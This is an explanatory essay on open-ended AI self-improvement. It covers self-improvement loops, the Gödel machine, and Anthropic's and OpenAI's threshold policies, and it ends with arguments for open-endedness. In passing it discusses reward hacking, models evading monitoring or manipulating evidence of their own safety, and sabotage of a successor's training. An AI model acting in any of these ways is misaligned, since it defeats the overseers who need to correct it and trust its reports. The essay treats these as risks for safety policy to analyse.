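# Should an AI be allowed to improve its own capabilities without a human-specified target task?

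## What it means for an AI to improve itself without a set target

In AI research, self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable by changing its own weights, code, tools or training data, or that it builds a more capable successor. Most self-improvement today is task-anchored, meaning that people choose a task or a score beforehand and the system works towards it. In open-ended improvement, the AI itself chooses what to get better at. Whether to allow open-ended improvement was long a question for theorists, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that self-improvement has now become a practical matter. Leading systems can program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently over long periods. AI companies have started to pursue self-improvement, while many of the people involved ask whether anyone should start the process.

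AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI generation designs and builds a more capable next one, with little or no human work. If a company's AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide what to build, the company can have a lot of AI R&D automation without any recursive self-improvement.

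Writers differ on how little human involvement the term requires. Conitzer's definition (an AI creates a better AI, which creates a better one, and so on) doesn't mention people. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, a primer for the news site Axios, describes models building better versions of themselves "without human guidance". That phrase could mean that humans did not set a goal, did not give permission, or did not monitor the process.

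### What an AI can change about itself

A system like Claude is built around a neural network. The network's weights, usually many billions of numbers, determine what it produces from a given input, and training adjusts them. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the network that let the model act as an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes editing the scaffold as the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself, because the agent can open and change it. An agent can also write or select training examples for a later training run, or help build a new model.

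In that last case the word "self" applies only loosely, because the model doing the work does not change. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, and the answer varies from case to case. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres. Google used both discoveries in the infrastructure on which it develops AI, but AlphaEvolve's own weights stayed the same.

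The changes also last for different lengths of time. When a model revises a draft, the gain lasts only until the conversation ends. Edited tools, edited memory files and new weights persist after it.

The evaluator is whatever judges a candidate's quality, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human rater. Chen and colleagues include it in their definition because "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Their main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, where the evaluator is external and fixed, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system changes the criteria along with itself. This is similar to the distinction between task-anchored and open-ended improvement, but not identical, because an AI could choose its own target and leave the evaluator unchanged. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about bounded self-refinement, so the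 research literature is a much better guide to task-anchored improvement than to open-ended improvement.

### How one cycle runs

Autoresearch, a small framework released in 2026 by the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a clear example of the cycle. A user gives an agent a working set-up for training a small language model and leaves it overnight. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and scores it on how well it predicts text held back from training. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. According to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night. It may modify only the training script.

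*Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of such loops, describes some accepted edits that would not surprise an engineer, such as a small change to one setting of the optimizer (the routine that turns errors into weight changes), a swap of one standard network component for another, and the use of longer passages of training text in smaller batches.

The rule for keeping an edit fits on one line. In *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026), where the trained model has to pick out solar panels in images, *c* is the current training program, Δ is the proposed edit, and *m* is the score after an hour of training. The agent keeps the edit if

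*m*(*c* + Δ) > *m*(*c*)

and otherwise goes back to *c*. A failed run counts as a rejection. The agent gets at most 24 logged experiments, counting the baseline run, and it cannot touch the evaluator or train on the images that the evaluator uses. With the network's design frozen as well, all this comes close to an ordinary automated search over settings. The difference is that the agent can propose edits that nobody listed in advance.

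An agent can apply the same cycle to a model's weights. In *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), the agent picks a weakness to work on, prepares training data, does a short trial run to catch errors, and trains a candidate model. The candidate answers the same validation questions as its parent, under the same conditions. If it does no better, the parent remains the starting point for the next attempt.

*RSI-Opt* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the optimizer during training. The model's design, the order of the data, the error measure and the number of updates stay fixed. A new optimizer that crashes in a short trial is rolled back. The agent sees training losses and diagnostic reports but never the final score, which a separate evaluator computes after the run. This makes reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what people intended) harder.

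### Three meanings of "without a target"

Sometimes improving without a set target means that the AI invents its own practice tasks. In this approach, called self-play training, a model both writes problems and solves them. People usually still choose the subject and how answers are checked, so the AI does not decide what the problems are for.

It can also mean that people tell the AI only to get better, without saying at what. This is the most literal reading and the hardest to define, because the cycle above cannot run without a score. As Salvaggio puts it, something has to generate a signal. Without a human target, the AI has to find or make its own.

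It can also mean that the AI sets the research agenda by deciding which problems deserve work. A mild version of this is already ordinary engineering. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), engineers specify the metric, the data and the time budget. They may also list directions to explore, but if they don't, the agent reads the code and earlier experiments and develops its own directions for improving the engineers' metric. Anthropic gave agents more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. The agents received an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

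Chen and colleagues separate two parts of an agenda that are easy to confuse: judging a proposed direction and coming up with the questions. Judging a direction is a kind of checking, and researchers can test it. Coming up with questions includes noticing that a question is no longer worth asking even though the work on it still scores well. No evaluator, however good, will catch that, because an evaluator takes the question as given.

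### One script, four instructions

When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Suppose the code trained the AI's own successor, so that speeding it up counted as self-improvement. Loosening the instruction step by step then makes these distinctions easier to see.

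| Instruction | What people have fixed | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Make this training script faster and pass these tests." | The script, the measure and the checks | Which edits to try |
| "Find out why training is slow and fix it." | The goal | Where the trouble lies, how to measure it, what to change |
| "Work out what would most improve our next model, and do it." | A general purpose | Which problem to take on, and so which target to aim at |
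| "Improve yourself." | Only that there should be improvement | What counts as better, and everything that follows from it |

Claude models have rapidly become better at making a training script run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not carry over to real training runs. They are useful for comparing the models with each other and with a human researcher.

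The next two instructions resemble the way a company assigns work to people as they gain experience. Anthropic's example of this progression goes from repairing an export button, to investigating why a network slows down under load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. Using data up to May 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could find a method for solving an underspecified problem once people had supplied the goal, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

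"Find out why training is slow" is still task-anchored improvement, because people chose the task, even if they left the measuring to the AI. "Work out what would most improve our next model" is a borderline case. It is open-ended because the AI picks what to get better at, but it becomes a task set by people if a manager reads the AI's choice and adopts it as the target before any work starts.

The instruction "improve yourself" is open-ended, though perhaps less so in practice than it sounds. An AI given that instruction might use public benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, in which case humans have still chosen its targets. If it writes its own tests instead, nobody else has agreed that passing them is worth anything.

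### Who sets the target, who approves, who watches

People debating self-improvement tend to group three separate questions under "human control": how free the AI is to choose its target, whether anyone has to agree to its steps, and whether anyone is following the work. Treating these as one question hides real disagreements.

Human approval, or sign-off, means that a specified step may not go ahead until an authorised person agrees to it. Monitoring is a weaker control, in which people or software follow what the AI does and may step in, but the work continues unless they do.

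People often give an AI a target without approving each step. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people set up and launched the loop but did not choose the trials after that. The agents proposed edits, ran them, read the measurements and the crashes, and decided what to try next. Karpathy's loop works the same way, and because it runs overnight, there may well be nobody watching it.

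An AI can improve itself without a set target and still need human approval. For example, someone could tell it to improve itself but insist on signing off every change. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) attributes to a group of international scientists the red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. An AI that chose its own aims would respect that line if a person approved each change. An AI that edited itself overnight to raise a fixed score might cross it, depending on whether one approval at launch covers a hundred edits.

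Someone can monitor an agent that picks its own goals and needs no permission, for example by reading its logs. People can also approve work without monitoring it. A manager might approve a plan on Monday and not check on it until Friday.

Descriptions of current practice often cover who sets the target or who approves the changes, but not both. An OpenAI employee told Axios that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as people direct, Scribner reports. In this account people set at least the general aim, but it is unclear whether anyone approves each run. The common phrase "human in the loop" covers approval but not the target. On the scale that Chen and colleagues use, a person may review each change (in the loop), audit the outcomes of an automatic process and decide on deployment (on the loop), or be absent (a closed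 loop). The scale classifies who validates an improvement and, by their own account, takes the objective as given. Company policies add a separate criterion, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

### Good's machine and Schmidhuber's machine

The idea long predates any system that could try it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument relies only on general ability and doesn't involve anyone giving the machine a goal. Good left open how much better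 each machine would be than the last.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came into wide use later, through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the system that starts the process "seed AI".

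Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a very different machine on paper, one that can rewrite any part of itself but only in the service of a fixed goal. The goal is a utility function *u*, which its designers write down at the start. A typical one is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

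Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r* the reward at each time step, *t* the present and *T* the end of the machine's life. The initial software also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever the designers know about the environment. While one part of the program gets on with ordinary work, another searches for pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. It carries out a rewrite only once it has proved that

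*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the code as it is).

The right-hand side is hard to exceed because leaving the code alone lets the search continue, so its value includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber proves that a rewrite that passes is therefore the best available by the machine's own standard. The rewrite may replace anything, including the part that searches for proofs. It may even replace *u*, but only if the new utility function is provably better according to the old one. This condition prevents the machine from switching to a bogus goal that promises huge rewards.

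The drawback is that the Gödel machine ignores every change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Some improvements are unprovable in principle, as follows from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, for whom the machine is named, and many more would take too long to prove. A fixed goal also doesn't guarantee a sensible outcome. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the most rewarding behavior is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its own software and become dumb, because that is the best choice under its utility function.

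People set a Gödel machine's target, but they don't approve its individual rewrites, because each one must be backed by a proof. The loops that engineers run today also have a set target, but they keep an edit if it raises a score, without requiring a proof. In the solar-panel case, that score was measured on 256 validation images. A higher score is far weaker evidence about future performance than a theorem.

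## What AI companies' policies permit and when they call for a stop

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their AI systems help improve AI, and neither company's safety policy requires people to choose the target. Each company promises stronger safeguards once AI accelerates AI research by a stated amount or can do the research without people. If AI reaches the upper level in OpenAI's policy, the policy also calls for a halt in development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations.

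The companies wrote these policies themselves and have rewritten them several times. Even so, such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers several catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold relevant to self-improvement covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. This threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

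For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It expects this field to suit AI systems' current strengths and finds progress there easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could by itself very quickly bring about all the other dangers on its list.

Anthropic can cross the threshold by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic would cross the threshold once its models had this ability, even if it kept all of those employees.

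Acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen under those circumstances over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still more acceleration.

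Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it may sound, because progress in AI compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup":

3 × 3 = 9

If capability inputs grow 9-fold in an ordinary year, doubling the rate of progress fits two years of growth into one, so they grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. More generally, if an ordinary year multiplies capability inputs by *g*, a year at *s* times the normal speed multiplies them by *g*<sup>*s*</sup>.

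We can use the same numbers to estimate how much the AI would have to contribute. If computing power still grew only threefold, because nobody can build data centres any faster, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year (81 ÷ 3 = 27). That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so such progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, since doubling the input to research need not double its output.

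The company has had trouble defining this threshold. In February 2026, the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers thought this might refer to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public record of policy changes that the April version specifies progress in overall capabilities to remove the ambiguity.

In July, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress shrink enough that the actual pace stays flat. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, since a flat trend could well stay flat. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to catch a runaway loop, and Anthropic does describe it as an attempt to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But it also means that AI could come to do a very large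 share of the company's research without triggering the acceleration test. That would leave only the replacement test, which requires AI that could take over from the entire research staff.

### What Anthropic commits to and what it only recommends

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the recommendations are much more demanding.

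Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research projects and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. The company also aims for an "eyes on everything" state in its AI development. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying conduct by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the constitution, the public document that sets out the values and behavior Claude should have. The company would publish the results in a risk report, which at least one outside expert would review.

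Anthropic has already done some of this. It launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks another goal, better internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses), as complete in October. The company compared an automated system with outside bug bounty participants at finding holes in the filters that block help with biological weapons. This work is useful, and the policy lists it under automated research, but it reveals little about whether anyone can oversee an AI that is improving itself.

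Under the industry recommendations, which are about outcomes, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, could use its products or stolen model weights to become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models have not picked up dangerous goals in training or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic adds a complication specific to automated research. By then, AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so anyone weighing that evidence would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it.

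Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough. Even its own safety goals, published in a separate roadmap, are "not hard commitments".

The firmest promises concern procedure. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use may pose significantly greater risks from automated research than earlier models, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to report the risks of large-scale, fully autonomous research, but does not forbid it.

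### How the promise to pause became conditional

The original policy of September 2023 was stricter. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each one needed. GovAI recounts that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and that commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

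Anthropic added self-improvement to its policy in stages. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint and added one for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective computing scale.

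On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research. Its nearest equivalent covers AI systems that companies rely on so heavily that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, for example by manipulating their successors' training.

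Version 3.0 also ended the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

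An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
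| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover the case that motivated the change. If Anthropic and two competitors are equally advanced and one competitor has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors are not all careful. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't know which situation it is in. It can still pause for other reasons, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer,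 but that leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

People who had trusted the earlier promise criticized the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic would presumably agree about the flexibility, since it says that lists of required controls, written in advance for AI that does not exist yet, turned out to be too rigid.

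### OpenAI's two levels of self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names AI self-improvement as one of the three categories of capability the company tracks most closely, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. It defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including by making itself more capable. OpenAI separated this category from other kinds of autonomy in April 2025, reasoning that a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo.

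A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. At this level, the framework specifically requires security controls that meet its High standard, to protect the model against theft and tampering. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before OpenAI uses them widely inside the company, but it has no such specific requirement for self-improvement. OpenAI treats High in self-improvement as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made major investments in safety and security.

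The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which the framework equates with recursive self-improvement. Either of two indicators is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is achieving a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The company would then produce 13 generations a year instead of two or three.

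At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires that such safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model, so OpenAI would have to meet the standard as well as write it before resuming. The framework does not make the halt permanent or require people to go back to choosing what the AI works on.

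OpenAI's speed criterion is much harder to meet than Anthropic's. In the terms of Anthropic's example, a fivefold speed-up would turn a 9-fold yearly gain into a gain of 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold. The two companies measure different things, so the exact figure matters little, but steadily accelerating research would probably meet Anthropic's speed test well before OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold also calls for a stricter response, a halt, whereas Anthropic's calls mainly for security work, monitoring and published analysis.

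| | Anthropic: automated R&D | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Models could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost | Every researcher in effect gains a mid-career engineer | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Speed | Double the rate of progress | No figure | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Main consequence | Security projects, monitoring, risk reports with outside review | High-standard security controls | Halt until safeguards meet a Critical standard |
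| Does it matter who set the target? | No | No | No |

It is unclear how literally OpenAI would take the word "halt". Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level, in the cybersecurity category, for which the framework prescribes the same halt. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it described stricter security controls under which development could continue safely. It paused some training but continued other work on Astra wherever the new controls were in place. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation and set out stronger safeguards for release. If OpenAI followed this precedent after a finding of Critical self-improvement, it might stop only some work and resume it gradually.

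### OpenAI's planned revision and its framework for regulators

The framework is due for revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a broader approach that would link monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training through to release, but it seems not to have published a revised framework by early December. The definitions of self-improvement from April 2025 therefore appear to stand.

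OpenAI introduced one stopping rule without waiting for the revision. Software now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and developers adjust it towards what earns reward.) Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

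This rule applies to conduct rather than capability, so it could stop a slowly improving model that breaks out of its test environment but allow a very fast self-improver that stays within its permissions. It limits open-ended improvement only if the AI's choice of target leads to behavior that looks like a security violation.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It lists self-improvement among the possible causes of losing control of a model, and sorts models into three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. In the highest tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule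 out that it is evading human control.

The legal framework sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the legal framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. It covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks that result from a model getting around oversight. This limit is significant for self-improvement, because a self-improvement loop could run inside a company for a long time before it led to a product.

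### Whether the target makes any difference

If a company tells an agent to "improve yourself", and the agent picks its own goals but makes slow progress, it would cross neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's. If people instead hand out thousands of narrow tasks, each with a fixed score, and together these double the pace of AI progress, that would meet Anthropic's acceleration test, even though people chose every target.

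The thresholds do not separate task-anchored from open-ended improvement, but they are indirectly connected to the distinction. Research scientists decide which problems are worth working on, so a model that could fully substitute for them would have to be able to make those decisions too, as would a system that could do OpenAI's "fully automated" research. Both companies therefore treat the ability to choose targets as part of what makes a system dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, whether or not people have given the system permission to choose them.

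OpenAI could have written such a condition, since it comes close to one elsewhere in the framework. By one definition, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI also studies, but doesn't track as closely, "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. But the self-improvement category contains nothing about how specific the instructions were.

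Anthropic comes closest to restricting the direction of improvement with its plan to search its logs for training that departs from Claude's constitution. The search should flag, for example, a system's decision to train its successor on data that encourages deception. But this is monitoring rather than approval, so the system could still choose any target compatible with the constitution.

Neither policy requires human approval for each change an AI makes to itself or its successor. People approve decisions at a higher level. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Neither arrangement clearly satisfies the red line on explicit human approval in *Bare Minimum Mitigations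 for Autonomous AI Development*.

The companies' self-improvement thresholds focus on speed for understandable reasons. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight practices can identify them. This concern applies equally to a fast self-improvement loop with a fixed target and one without. However, the self-improvement thresholds don't cover slow improvement in a direction that nobody chose. Other thresholds may apply if the system becomes able to carry out sabotage or serious cyberattacks.

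### Late warnings and self-assessment

A threshold that depends on speed can trigger late. By the time OpenAI's lagging indicator has held for three months, at four weeks a generation, the company will have built about three generations of models. The leading indicator should trigger earlier, but OpenAI does not define how much better than a human scientist an agent must be, or at which parts of the job.

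Anthropic tries to get round the delay by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected future models. Forecasts have their own difficulty, because the test compares progress with what it would have been if AI had contributed little. As AI contributes more and the last period without it becomes more distant, that baseline becomes more of an estimate. Anthropic itself suggests that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

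Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. Full external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own people or governing bodies decide whether those two conditions are met.

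The policy contains some checks on this. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewer, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. OpenAI's framework gives outsiders a smaller role. It provides for independent testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and a suitable tester is available, and the advisory group may ask for outside opinions.

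In at least one case, an outside evaluator's judgment differed from the company's. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. Well-informed people can look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Under the policy, Anthropic's judgment is the one that counts.

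Loose wording makes such disagreements more likely. It is unclear how strong a "strong argument" must be, or when automation has contributed "substantially" to a doubling. Even "double the rate of progress", which sounds exact, requires a way to combine very different abilities into one measure of capability. Anthropic defends this looseness by arguing that the field moves too fast for anyone to specify the right tests in advance, but it concedes that, as a result, developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

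### What happens when a competitor goes ahead

OpenAI's policy also has a competitor clause, which lets it lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

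That last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would keep OpenAI from dropping to a careless rival's level, but it would still allow a gradual decline. If OpenAI relaxed its rules to just above those of one competitor, a third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's new level to relax its own, and so on. Because the clause applies to both High and Critical systems, as worded it might even let OpenAI weaken the safeguards it needs before it can resume development halted over self-improvement.

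Both companies reasonably argue that a lone pause might achieve little. But competition would probably be fiercest just as AI research began to accelerate sharply, because even a short lead could then grow quickly, and that is when their promises to stop would be weakest. Anthropic has started to treat the pace of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any one model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

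## The arguments for and against, and the models behind them

The companies' thresholds do not depend on who chose the target. Researchers who study open-ended systems think this matters a great deal, but they disagree about why. Some expect AI to stall unless it can set its own tasks, while others expect people to lose control of AI that does so.

### Running out of human-written tasks

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, presents the main technical argument for open-ended improvement. It argues that a superhuman AI would have to keep making discoveries that people have not made. Training on a fixed set of human data cannot sustain this, because a learner eventually absorbs everything the data contains. Superhuman AI would therefore require systems that keep generating new problems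 and evidence for themselves.

The paper defines open-endedness through an observer who watches what a system produces (game strategies, say, or aircraft designs) and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The system is novel if there is always a later product that is harder to predict from what the observer knows now:

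for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*)

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict:

ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static is not novel for long, because the observer soon learns that it is random and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

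Hughes and colleagues point to systems that levelled off. AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to fade. But the size of AdA's neural network was also a limit, so this doesn't clearly show that the tasks ran out. POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, has a clearer limit, because it will produce nothing new once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its designers' format can describe.

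David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) for AI systems that learn mainly from the results of their own actions, for example by designing and running experiments in medicine. They admit that learning this way provides "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene", in a passage that Weston and Foerster quote in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025).

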